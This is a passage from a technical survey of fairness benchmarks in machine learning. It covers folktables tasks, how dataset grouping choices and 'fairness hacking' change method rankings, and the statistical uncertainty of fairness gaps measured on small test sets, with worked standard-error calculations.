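| ACSMobility, race | 0.1 ± 0.2 | no |

The gap in German credit is sizeable but varies too much between runs. In three of the five folktables tasks (public coverage, mobility and employment), the gaps by sex and race are measured precisely but are very small. Replacing Adult with folktables therefore solves the sample size problem but can leave almost no gap for a fairness method to reduce.

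This may also explain FairGround's first choice, ACSPublicCoverage with race, which agreed least with all the other combinations. Han et al. would have found almost no gap to close there. A method that reduces large gaps elsewhere cannot do so on this combination, and may even rank below a method that leaves the predictions unchanged.

The main part of Han and colleagues' benchmark covers only in-processing methods, with 14 tabular and image datasets and more than 45,000 runs in total. A penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Few earlier comparisons had included this penalty. It did well on tables and less well on images.

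Adversarial debiasing was the least stable method. A larger penalty usually produced a smaller gap with the other methods, but the results for adversarial debiasing scattered with no clear pattern. FairGround ranks it among the better methods. Both findings could be true if adversarial debiasing sometimes closes the gap by losing most of its accuracy, which would give it a good fairness rank and make it hard to control.

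### Two groups, several attributes or every combination

Defrance and colleagues argued in 2024 that asking for the best method on each dataset is the wrong question, because the answer also depends on how someone frames the problem. Their benchmark, ABCFair, varies four things: the stage of intervention, the format of the sensitive attribute, the definition of fairness, and whether the output is a score or a yes-or-no decision. It uses one formula throughout:

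violation = the largest value, over all groups, of |group's rate ÷ overall rate − 1|

The hypothetical lender approved 65% of men, 48% of women and 59.3% of everyone. The men's rate is 10% above the overall rate and the women's is 19% below it, so the violation is 0.19.

The sensitive attribute can take three formats. The binary format has two groups. The parallel format covers several attributes separately, such as sex and race. The intersectional format covers every combination of attributes, such as Black women. On ACSPublicCoverage, one unmodified model's scores had a demographic parity violation of 0.046 in the binary format, 0.17 in the parallel and 0.48 in the intersectional.

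Part of that increase follows from arithmetic. The rate for all women is an average over women of each race, so at least one of those smaller groups must be as far from the overall rate as women as a whole are. Smaller groups also have noisier rates, and the formula uses the most extreme one.

The choice of format changed which methods looked usable. Label flipping, a preprocessing method that changes some of the training labels, met every limit in the binary format with no loss of AUROC, but met none in the parallel format. Preprocessing methods in general had trouble reaching very small violations.

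Results also depended on the definition of fairness. In the parallel format, a preprocessing method called Data Repairer met the loosest limit on demographic parity but none of the limits on equal opportunity, which it does not target. Two in-processing methods did reasonably well on equal opportunity even though they do not target it either. This partly contradicts Islam and colleagues' finding that a method's results are unpredictable on fairness definitions it does not target.

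Rankings reversed most clearly when the type of output changed. When Defrance and her co-authors measured fairness on scores, one of the penalties they tested lost no AUROC at any limit. When they used yes-or-no decisions in the parallel format, the same penalty failed the two stricter limits. Only constrained training and postprocessing met those limits, and both had done badly on scores. The dataset has more than a million rows, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal.

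### How an age cutoff reverses a result

Researchers often do not report choices like these. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 papers published up to 2021. For half of the experiments that predicted a label, readers would have to guess which features the researchers used, or could not tell at all. Only 39% of the experiments came with source code.

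Papers that use COMPAS handle race in very different ways. Of the 59 that explained what they did with it, one kept all six categories, 38 deleted people from some groups, and 20 merged groups. These papers used eight versions of the attribute, and 53 papers ended up with only two groups.

The team then measured the effect on the Bank dataset, which records a Portuguese bank's calls to sell deposit accounts. Nine papers had used seven different versions of it. They used one of two files, treated age, job or marital status as the sensitive attribute, and split age into two groups in three ways.

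Simson and colleagues trained 13 ordinary models on each version and ranked them, averaging over ten splits. The rankings by F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.747. For equalized odds difference, the average correlation was 0.04, so a model's fairness rank in one version barely predicted its rank in another. In one run, the second-fairest model under one version was the second-least fair under another. The fairness-aware methods from Friedler's 2018 comparison were similarly unstable.

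A small made-up example shows how the grouping alone can do this. Suppose two models try to identify the clients who will open an account:

| | Under 25 | 25 to 59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who opened an account | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| Share identified by model A | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Share identified by model B | 50% | 60% | 50% |

One grouping in the literature compares clients aged 25 to 60 with everyone else. Under that grouping, model A identifies 60% of each group, so its equal opportunity difference is zero. Model B identifies 60% of one group and 50% of the other, a difference of 10 points, so model A looks fairer.

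If we instead compare clients under 25 with older clients, model A identifies 40% of the younger group and 62% of the older group, a gap of 22 points. Model B identifies 50% and 59%, a gap of 9 points, so it looks fairer. Neither model has changed, but the first grouping averaged model A's poor results for young clients with its good results for older ones, which hid the gap.

Noise probably contributed to the instability in the real data. In the file that Han and colleagues used, only about one client in 39 belongs to the smaller age group. A 30% test split would contain about 320 clients from that group, of whom roughly 37 opened an account if they did so at the average rate. With one group's rate based on so few people, the ranking of 13 models with similar gaps could easily change.

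### One model, 28 evaluations

Analysts make many such choices in a single project, and the choices interact. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, used multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology that runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. They applied it to ACSPublicCoverage, with race as the sensitive attribute. Nine design choices, such as the type of model, how to divide income into bands and where to put the cutoff, gave 61,440 combinations.

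The equalized odds difference ranged from 0 to 1. The choice that explained the most variation, 37.5%, was how to stratify the split, meaning whether to force the training and test sets to have the same mix of labels, races or both. The interaction between stratification and the cutoff explained another 31.3%. A cutoff that gave a different prediction to only the lowest-scoring 10% of people produced the least fair models when the split was stratified by label, but the fairest on average under every other kind of split.

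The way the records were shuffled mattered more than the type of model, probably because some groups were tiny. The main analysis kept nine racial categories separate and took the largest difference between any two. The smallest category made up about 0.01% of the data, so a test split of 40,000 people would contain about four of its members. If only one of the four has public insurance, the group's true positive rate is either 0 or 1, and that one prediction can decide the model's score.

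The same weakness makes it easy to choose a flattering result. The team evaluated each finished model in 28 ways. They merged the racial categories or kept them separate, included small groups or left them out, and used the full test set or one of six subsets, such as San Francisco. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 0.638 in the standard evaluation and zero in another.

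Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until the result is statistically significant. The 94.5% figure probably overstates what an honest analyst would encounter. Testing only in San Francisco evaluates the classifier on a different population, and most careful analysts would not report a rate based on four people. But a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell which evaluation produced it.

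They recommend publishing the results of all the evaluations, which takes little computation because it requires no retraining. Exploring the design choices takes more, but a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, was enough to identify the most important choices.

### What benchmarks use in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks still combine the old datasets with folktables, and the number of repetitions varies widely.

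| Benchmark | Data | Repetitions | Smallest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simson and colleagues, 2025 | 44 datasets | 5 | 118 rows |
| Oldfield and colleagues, 2025 | Adult, Bank, COMPAS, German credit, MEPS | none reported | 1,000 rows |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026 | Adult, COMPAS, ACSIncome for Utah, simulated data | 20 | 5,050 rows |
| Kenfack and colleagues, 2026 | 120 folktables tasks, 12 tasks from six older benchmarks | 3 | not comparable |

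Some earlier teams used 50 or 100 splits. Three repetitions may be enough for a large census dataset, but they show little about how stable a method is on a small one.

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) compared four preprocessing methods, partly by measuring the training labels before and after each one. One of the methods, learning fair representations, made all 1,000 German credit labels positive, which gives a perfect disparate impact ratio but makes the dataset useless for training a classifier. On COMPAS, it reduced positive labels from 2,795 to 161.

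They also concluded that Feldman's feature adjustment does little by itself because the label gaps stayed exactly the same, but that method changes only the features, so it could not have changed those gaps. Reweighing removed the gaps completely because its weights are designed to do so. Judging which method works better requires the predictions of a trained model, which the paper presents for only one of the four methods, reweighing, and only on Adult.

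Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found that the feature adjustment had little effect, this time on predictions. They suspect their data preparation was responsible, because it was identical for every method and did not meet the conditions the adjustment needs. Friedler's rule of giving every method the same data prevents one kind of unfair comparison but can introduce another if the shared format suits some methods better than others.

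Their 20 repetitions are the most in the table, but the paper describes the training/test split as fixed in one place and random in another. If the split was fixed, the repetitions show how much the models vary but not how much the results depend on which people are in the test set.

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, studied a newer kind of model that learns from many tables in advance, then makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples, without further training. Their version, FairTFM, also learns to ignore whichever column the user marks as sensitive. Compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, it reduced unfairness by 32–75% and accuracy by 2–11%.

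The 120 main tasks combine the five folktables problems with three sensitive attributes and eight states. They all draw on one survey, and the same person can appear in several of them. In 48 of the tasks, the sensitive attribute is sex or race and the problem is public coverage, mobility or employment, and Han and colleagues found very small gaps for these combinations. Averaging over all 120 tasks gives a stable overall figure, but it could hide that a method does well where the gaps are large and badly where they are small, or the reverse. The 12 tasks from older benchmarks are useful for checking whether the results hold on data from other sources.

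## How uncertain is a fairness gap measured on a small test set?

On the usual test split of German credit, a measured gap in true positive rates between younger and older borrowers has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Adult's test split has 30 times as many people, but the margin of error for the gap between men and women is still about five points. By comparison, many of the interventions in FairGround changed a score by less than one point.

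These margins apply to a finished model, so they cover test sampling error but not training variance.

### The standard error of a gap

The hypothetical lender's model approved 112 of the 140 men who repaid and 42 of the 60 women who did. Suppose that, over an unlimited number of borrowers, it would approve a share p₁ of the men who repay and p₀ of the women. The error in the measured gap follows in three steps:

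1. The test split contains m₀ women who repaid, and the model approves each of them with probability p₀. The number it approves therefore has a binomial distribution, with variance m₀p₀(1 − p₀).
2. Dividing that number by m₀ gives the measured rate and divides the variance by m₀², which leaves p₀(1 − p₀)/m₀. The men's rate has the variance p₁(1 − p₁)/m₁.
3. The men and women are different people, so the errors in their rates are independent and the variances add up.

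The square root of the total is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far a measured gap tends to be from the true one:

s = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/m₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/m₀ )

The 95% confidence interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 × s. The true rates are unknown, so in practice s is calculated from the measured rates.

For the lender, the men contribute 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 140 = 0.0011 to the variance of the gap, and the women contribute 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60 = 0.0035. The standard error is the square root of the sum, 0.068, so the 95% interval for the gap is 0.10 ± 0.13.

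Three quarters of the variance in the gap comes from the women, because there are fewer of them. Testing the model on an unlimited number of men who repaid would shrink the margin of error only from 13.4 points to 11.6. Adding 60 more women who repaid would shrink it to 10.5.

The counts m₁ and m₀ depend on the metric, because each rate is calculated over different people. The lender's equalized odds difference of 0.15 is the gap in false positive rates between the 60 men and the 40 women among those who defaulted, and its margin of error is 0.16.

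The disparate impact ratio needs a slightly different calculation, because it divides one rate by another. The standard error of its natural logarithm is approximately

√( (1 − p₁)/(m₁p₁) + (1 − p₀)/(m₀p₀) )

where the rates are now approval rates. The lender's ratio of 0.74 has an interval from 0.59 to 0.93. The four-fifths threshold of 0.8 is well inside it, so 300 borrowers are too few to tell whether the model meets that rule.

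### Margins on the standard datasets

The table below applies the formula to test splits of one third of each dataset. The true positive rates for COMPAS and Adult come from Le Quy and colleagues, who tested a logistic regression on a single split of each dataset. Their figures by race also imply about 60 white defendants with a violent rearrest in the test split, fewer than the 80 that an average rearrest rate would give. The 85% for German credit is assumed, but it is a typical value.

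| Dataset and groups | People with a positive label | True positive rates | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit: younger and older borrowers | 37 and 197 | 85% and 85% | ±13 points |
| COMPAS, violent rearrest: white and Black defendants | 60 and 135 | 18% and 18% | ±12 points |
| COMPAS, rearrest: white and Black defendants | 270 and 550 | 21% and 60% | ±6 points |
| Adult: women and men | 370 and 2,100 | 32% and 30% | ±5 points |

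On German credit, the 37 young borrowers account for 84% of the variance. The false positive rates are even less certain, because only about 27 young and 73 older borrowers in the test split broke their contracts. The logistic regression approved about three quarters of these borrowers, which gives the gap in false positive rates a margin of 19 points. The demographic parity difference uses all 334 people and has a margin of about 11 points.

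A six-point margin of error is small enough to detect a large gap. On COMPAS, the logistic regression correctly flagged 60% of the Black defendants who were rearrested and 21% of the white ones, a gap of 39 points that is far too large to be sampling error. The margin becomes a problem when a benchmark compares methods that have already reduced the gap to a few points.

For violent rearrest, the same kind of model flagged 18% of the Black defendants with a positive label and none of the 60 white ones. The table uses 18% for both groups because the formula would give a rate of zero no sampling error. But a model that flags 3% of such white defendants in the long run would still flag none in a sample of 60 about 16% of the time. Tiny groups and rates near 0% or 100% need other kinds of interval.

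Adult's margin is wider than you would expect from the size of its test split. If the margin depended only on the total number of people, Adult's would be 5.5 times narrower than German credit's, or 2.3 points, because its test split is 30 times as large. But women above the income cutoff make up only 3.7% of Adult, while young borrowers who kept to their contracts make up 11% of German credit. Adult's smaller group is therefore only ten times as large as German credit's, which would reduce the margin to about four points. Adult's lower rate widens the margin again, because p(1 − p) is 0.21 at a rate of 30% and 0.13 at 85%.

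The logistic regression's true positive rate on Adult was 1.9 points higher for women than for men. That is well within the margin, so it isn't clear which sex the model favours on this metric. The other metrics are much more precise. A third of Adult includes about 2,900 women and 4,700 men below the cutoff, so the gap in false positive rates has a margin of only one point. The margin for the demographic parity difference is 1.2 points.

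A minimum group size is therefore useful only if it counts the people used to compute the metric. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) uses only datasets in which each disadvantaged group has more than 1,000 people in the test set. This rule is sensible for demographic parity, which the paper studies, but it would be weaker protection for true positive rates, since only about 360 of the 3,200 women in the paper's Adult test set earned more than $50,000.

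Among the firefighters who passed in Ricci's test split, about five are Black or Hispanic and about 14 are white, so one person moves the true positive rate by about 20 points in the first group and seven in the second. Le Quy's logistic regression classified everyone correctly, so the formula again gives a margin of error of zero. But a model with an underlying true positive rate of only 55% would still get all five right about one time in 20. A perfect model is plausible on Ricci because one of the features determines the label, but five correct predictions alone would be poor evidence of that.

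### Resampling the test sets

Ji and colleagues measured the error directly by treating the full test split of each dataset as the whole population, so that they knew the "true" gap. They then drew 50, 100 or 200 labelled people from it at random, measured the gap in true positive rates, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. Many of the estimates were at least twice the true gap, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign.

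Even for a complete German credit test split, the formula gives the measured gap a standard error of 6.4 points. If a model's true gap is five points, the measured gap will have the wrong sign 22% of the time and will be more than twice the true gap another 22% of the time.

In a further experiment, they drew 100 random samples of each size and averaged the absolute error. The results below are for a small neural network and samples of 200 people.

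| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Average error, true positive rate gap | Average error, false positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.3 points | 3.2 points |
| Bank, age | 16.8 points | 1.5 points |
| COMPAS, violent rearrest, sex | 14.9 points | 2.5 points |
| COMPAS, rearrest, sex | 10.0 points | 5.3 points |
| German credit, age | 4.7 points | 8.6 points |

Both columns use samples of the same size, so the difference between them depends mostly on how many people have each label. A sample of 200 from Adult contains about seven women above the income cutoff. If the model identifies half of them, the formula gives a standard error of 20 points and an average absolute error of 16, almost exactly what the experiment found. The pattern reverses in German credit because most borrowers there have a positive label.

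The table also understates the error for German credit. Its test split has only 334 people, so a sample of 200 contains most of the population that defines the true gap. The usual correction factor is √(1 − 200/334) = 0.63, and dividing 4.7 by 0.63 gives an average error of about 7.5 points for borrowers in general. A sample of all 334 would have no error in this experiment, by definition, but it would still be off by about five points on average as an estimate for other borrowers.

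The same paper simulates how many labelled people are needed to estimate a fairness gap precisely. In the simulation, one group makes up 20% of the population, 20% of each group has a positive label, and the two groups' true positive rates are 95% and 90%. A test set needs at least 96,000 labelled people for a 95% chance of measuring this five-point gap to within one point.

The formula gives nearly the same answer. With n people in total, 0.04n are in the smaller group and have a positive label, and 0.16n are in the larger group and have one. Ji and colleagues don't specify which group has the lower rate. If it is the smaller group, the margin reaches one point when

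n = (1.96 ÷ 0.01)² × (0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.16) ≈ 98,000

If the larger group had the 90% rate, n would be only about 67,000, so the simulation must have given that rate to the smaller group. The remaining difference between 96,000 and 98,000 is small enough to be noise in a simulation with 10,000 runs.

A one-point margin of error requires so many people because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. A five-point margin would require a twenty-fifth as many, about 3,900. That is still more than ten times the size of the German credit test split, and with that margin, a measured gap of five points would be barely distinguishable from zero.

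One proposal for reducing the error in a measured fairness gap is to add unlabelled people to the test data and use Bayesian calibration to estimate their missing labels from the model's scores. Most benchmarks report only the measured gap.

### Why a fair model still shows a gap

Many benchmarks report only the absolute size of the gap, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. This makes models look less fair than they are.

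For a perfectly fair model whose measured gap has a standard error of s and roughly follows a bell curve, the average absolute gap is

s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

On German credit, where s = 6.4 points, that is 5.1 points. Averaging over more test sets makes this figure less variable but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

The equalized odds difference has a larger bias, because it takes the larger of two absolute gaps. The two are independent for a fixed model, since people with positive labels determine one and people with negative labels the other. If both have the same standard error, the average of the larger one is

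2s ÷ √π ≈ 1.13s

If the standard errors s₁ and s₂ differ, a model that treats both groups exactly alike has an average measured equalized odds difference of 0.8 × √(s₁² + s₂²). On German credit, the standard errors are about 6.4 points for the true positive rates and 9.8 for the false positive rates, so such a model would show a difference of about nine points, on average, between younger and older borrowers.

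The bias is smaller when the true gap is large, because the measured gap then rarely changes sign. With s = 6.4, the measured gap averages 10.3 points in absolute value when the true gap is ten points, and 6.6 when it is five. So if a fairness-aware method completely removed a five-point gap, the average absolute measured gap would fall only from 6.6 to 5.1. A reader who saw this 1.5-point improvement might reasonably conclude that the method hardly worked.

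A confidence interval computed from absolute gaps cannot extend below zero, however weak the evidence of a gap, because an absolute gap cannot be negative. It is safer to compute the interval for the signed gap and check whether it includes zero.

### The bias grows with the number of groups

When there are more than two groups, benchmarks often report the difference between the highest and lowest rate. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this and five other ways of summarizing differences among many groups, and found that all six exaggerate those differences. When they simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between five and 150 groups, the exaggeration increased with the number of groups, because each group became smaller and there were more chances of an extreme result.

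Suppose a model is tested on 5,000 people and is right about 90% of the people in every group. If the people are divided into ten groups, the highest and lowest measured accuracy will typically differ by about four points. If they are divided into 100 groups, the difference will be about 20 points. A developer who divided the same people by age and then by language could conclude that the model discriminates mainly by language, when the gap is larger only because there are more languages than age bands. Lum and colleagues worry that developers will then sacrifice accuracy to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

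Their correction starts from the variance of the measured rates across groups. On average, this equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the rates. Subtracting an estimate of the second part removes the bias:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average of p(1 − p)/m over the groups

Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s, and it is common in meta-analysis, where researchers use it to estimate how much results really vary between studies. If the corrected value is negative, they set it to zero, which brings back a little of the upward bias.

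With two groups, the correction subtracts s² from the squared gap. The lender's gap of 0.10 becomes √(0.10² − 0.068²) = 0.07. On German credit, a measured gap of five points would become zero, because it is smaller than its standard error. The correction removes the bias on average, but each corrected value is about as uncertain as before.

The usual way to get a confidence interval for the variance is the bootstrap, which draws people from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. It recalculates the variance, repeats this many times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each new sample adds its own sampling error to the error already in the test set, so the rates vary about twice as much as the correction assumes. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each bootstrap result and call this the double-corrected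 estimate.

The test used simulated data with 100 groups and 5,000 people. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true variance when every group had 50 people.

| | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group has the same true rate | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| True rates range from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The zero in the first column was inevitable because an uncorrected variance is positive unless every measured rate is identical. Its interval will therefore almost never include zero, even for a perfectly fair model.

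In their example with real data, they trained gradient-boosted trees on the Adult dataset, held out 30% of the people for testing, and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, but they would have done so almost regardless of whether there was a disparity, so this isn't strong evidence of one. The double-corrected intervals included zero.

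The corrected result isn't evidence that the model is fair, either. That test set includes about 130 American Indian and Eskimo people (0.9%) and about 15 people in the oldest age group. At the average rate, three or four of those 15 would have incomes above the cutoff. With so few people, a large disparity in true positive rates could easily go undetected.

### Young offenders and surgeons

The same problem arises in other data. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) predicted which of 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia would reoffend within five years of finishing an educational program. They held out 20% of the offenders, about 930 people, for testing and looked at 41 groups defined by sex, age, origin and province, alone or in combination. Every group had at least 100 people in the test set.

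They measured how well the predicted risks matched the actual rates of reoffending, and how well the model ranked people by risk. Even with the minimum of 100 people per group, they considered reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible because the results for small groups were so uncertain. The standard error formula also gives a wide margin. About 34% of the young people reoffended, so a group of 100 would have about 34 reoffenders, fewer than the 37 young borrowers in German credit. If a classifier identified 60% of them, the margin for the group's true positive rate would be more than 16 points, and comparing it with another group's rate would add more uncertainty.

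The same team also predicted depression from a national health registry, using a test set of about 160,000 people with at least 2,000 in every group. They could now see clear differences between groups, with AUROC ranging from 0.60 to 0.75.

They also warn that the usual measures of calibration error, the mismatch between predicted risks and actual rates, give higher values for smaller groups even when the predictions are equally good. Like the absolute gap, these measures can make predictions for a minority look poor merely because the test set contains few of its members.

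Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting a separate confidence interval for each group and leaving out the difference between groups. This gives readers more information, but a common mistake is to assume that if the intervals overlap, the gap between the groups is not statistically significant. If two groups of similar size each have a margin of ten points, the margin for the difference is about 14 points, not 20, so the intervals can overlap even when the gap is significant.

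A rare label can cause the same difficulty even in a very large dataset. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) used about 400,000 short biographies to train DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict people's occupations. They drew 50 samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, then trained a new model on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest.

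| Biographies in the sample | Biographies in the test set | People the model classified as surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 41 |
| 20,000 | 6,000 | 115 |
| 50,000 | 15,000 | 334 |
| 120,000 | 36,000 | 903 |

In most of the small samples, the model was worse at recognizing female surgeons than male ones, but in some it was better. A company with only one such sample could have reached either conclusion. Some of this variation comes from training, because each sample produced a new model.

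Sampling error alone could explain much of the gap in true positive rates between female and male surgeons. Only 15% of the surgeons are women, so a test set of 3,000 biographies has about 15 female surgeons and 87 male ones. With so few surgeons, and a model that recognized roughly 30% of them, the gap has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A newer language model would probably recognize more surgeons, but the test set would still have only about 15 women among them.

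The gap in the share of men and women whom the model classified as surgeons varied much less. Jourdan and colleagues recommend this metric, the demographic parity difference, for small datasets because it uses more people. However, the model classified only about 1.4% of everyone as surgeons, so the difference between such small shares could never vary by many points. They also acknowledge that sample size may be a poor reason to choose a metric. A company that wants to know whether its model overlooks qualified women would learn little from the demographic parity difference, even if the estimate were precise, because it doesn't measure that.

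Even the largest test sets leave considerable uncertainty about a fairness gap. A test set of 36,000 biographies has about 185 female surgeons. If the model recognizes 60% of surgeons, the gap between its recognition rates for women and men has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

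## When does a benchmark show that one method is fairer than another?

A single model's fairness gap can be off by 13 points on German credit, but comparing two methods depends on the error in the difference between their gaps. Benchmarks usually test every method on the same people, which makes that error smaller than the separate margins suggest. But published standard errors often understate it because they treat repeated splits of one dataset as if each contained new people.

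### Two models and 36 young applicants

Suppose a lender's test split contains 36 creditworthy young applicants, and the lender runs two models on all of them.

| | Model B approves | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model A approves | 27 | 4 |
| Model A refuses | 1 | 4 |

Model A approves 31 of the 36 (86%) and model B approves 28 (78%). If both approve 87% of the creditworthy older applicants, the equal opportunity difference is 1 point for model A and 9 points for model B. The 8-point gap between the models comes from a net difference of three decisions.

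The 31 applicants on whom the models agree don't help show which model is fairer. The models disagree on the other five, and model A approves four of them. If the models were equally good for young applicants, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and five tosses split 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, 37.5% of the time. Even a 5–0 split in either direction has a probability of 6.25%, so five disagreements can never reach the usual 5% threshold. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results.

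Pairing also reduces the standard error. If model A alone approves b people, model B alone approves c, and the group has m members, the standard error of the difference between their approval rates is

s = √(b + c − (b − c)²/m) ÷ m

For the 36 applicants this gives 6.1 points, or a 95% margin of 12 points. If the lender had tested each model on a different group of 36, the margin would be 18 points. Pairing helps because some applicants look risky to any model, so both models refuse them and they don't affect the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the lender would need about 150 creditworthy young applicants with pairing, or about 330 for each model without it.

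Pairing helps most when two models make nearly the same decisions, as when one is a copy of the other with new cutoffs. It helps less with methods that decide partly at random. Agrawal and colleagues built pairing into their measurements by dividing the fairness score after an intervention by the original model's score on the same split.

McNemar's test compares two trained models, but a benchmark is meant to compare methods, and retraining can change the result. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models in its experiments had radically different error rates by group. Combining many models' predictions left a false positive gap of 1.8 to 3 points on COMPAS, far below many published figures. The work concludes that choosing between a few individual models is unreliable.

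### Why ten splits are not ten samples

A researcher can retrain and retest an unstable method on many random splits, but the results are correlated because the splits share people, so the usual formula for the standard error of an average does not apply. For example, if a researcher twice holds out a random third of the 1,000 people in German credit, the two test sets share about 111 people and the two training sets share about 444.

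Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out the consequences. Let σ² be the variance of the result from one split, ρ the correlation between the results of any two splits, and J the number of splits. The average result then has the variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

Adding splits shrinks the second term but not the first. The observed spread between splits reflects only σ²(1 − ρ), because an error common to all the splits shifts their results together. Estimating the variance of the average from that spread therefore requires a multiplier of 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) instead of the usual 1/J.

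Nobody knows ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio replaced it with the share of the data in the test set. That turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set:

corrected standard error = S × √(1/J + n_test/n_train)

Here S is the standard deviation of the results across splits. With ten splits, each using two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing, the expression under the root is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.1 in the naive formula, so the corrected standard error is about 2.4 times the naive one.

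Suppose method A's gap is 4 points smaller than method B's on average over ten such splits, and the differences have a standard deviation of 5 points. The naive standard error is 1.6 points, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The corrected standard error is 3.9 points, which raises the p-value to about 0.33.

Studies that use more splits need a larger correction, because the naive formula treats each additional split as new evidence.

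| Study | Splits | Naive multiplier | Corrected multiplier | Naive standard error too small by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | 10, with a third held out | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.4 times |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 100, from ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation | 0.01 | 0.12 | 3.5 times |
| Chen and colleagues | 50, with 30% held out | 0.02 | 0.45 | 4.7 times |

(Ten-fold cross-validation divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the other nine.)

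The correction is approximate because it assumes that a model's error on a person depends on that person and on the size of the training set, but not on who was in the training set. Nadeau and Bengio call their substitute for ρ naive and note that it can make the estimate too large or too small. They drew 500 datasets of 300 examples from a large letter recognition file and compared two ordinary classifiers, using tests meant to raise a false alarm 10% of the time. The uncorrected test raised false alarms far more often than that. The corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below with its usual training and test proportions, and using more than 15 splits added little power. They measured prediction error, not fairness gaps, which depend on fewer people.

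### What repeated splits can measure

If a method makes nearly the same decisions whatever sample it trains on, more splits bring the corrected error down to the error from testing it once on everyone in the file. German credit contains about 110 young and 590 older borrowers who kept to their contracts. At an approval rate of 85%, testing on all of them would give the gap a margin of error of 7 points, compared with 13 for a single split. More splits cannot reduce the margin below 7 points because they all draw on the same people. If those 110 young borrowers happen to look riskier than young borrowers in general, adding splits will not correct for it.

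Repeated splits measure how much a method's results depend on which records are in the training and test sets. They can reveal that a method usually works but occasionally fails. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) correctly describes its intervals as "conditional on the dataset" because each seed splits the same rows again. One of its experiments on COMPAS instead resamples the whole dataset 200 times.

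*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* repeated five-fold cross-validation with 50 seeds and reports a baseline accuracy of 70.55% ± 0.11 points on German credit. But an accuracy measured on 1,000 borrowers has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so the reported interval is about 25 times too narrow to describe how the model would do on other borrowers.

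Chen and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which treats overlapping splits as independent and so makes differences look too certain. The test also ignores the fact that both methods were run on the same splits, which has the opposite effect. Readers cannot tell which error is larger without the results for each split. *Statistical Equity* (2020) used the same test on repeated splits of COMPAS and Adult, and chose it because results varied between splits.

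### The best-looking method

Suppose ten methods all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measured gap has an independent error of 6.5 points, about right for one test split of German credit. The lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean. The best-looking method is therefore expected to show a gap of

10 − 1.54 × 6.5 ≈ 0

A paper could report that this method had eliminated unfairness, even though its expected gap on new borrowers would still be 10 points. If the benchmark reports absolute gaps, the smallest of the ten would average about 2 points, which is almost as misleading.

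A shared test set reduces this effect. If any two methods' errors have a correlation of r, part of the error moves all ten gaps together and cannot change their order. Only the rest, 6.5 × √(1 − r), can make one method look better than another. In the example with 36 applicants, the correlation between the two models' errors is about 0.56. If every pair of the ten methods had that correlation, we would expect the best-looking one to show a gap of a little over 3 points. The shared error still affects the size of every gap, so the order of the methods is more trustworthy than the size of any one gap.

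Choosing hyperparameters, meaning a method's settings, on the test split makes the problem worse. Suppose two methods have a true gap of 10 points at every setting, but one method has a single setting and the other has 20. If the part of the error that is independent across settings is 3 points, the best of the 20 settings will show a gap of about 4.4 points on average. The second method will look almost six points fairer only because it was tested with more settings.

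Real benchmarks try more settings for some methods than for others. Friedler and colleagues searched 21 settings for Feldman's feature adjustment, 11 for Calders and Verwer's method, and ten for one of the parameters of Zafar's. Picking each method's settings on separate validation data prevents the extra settings from biasing the test result. But declaring the best of ten test results the winner still favors a lucky method.

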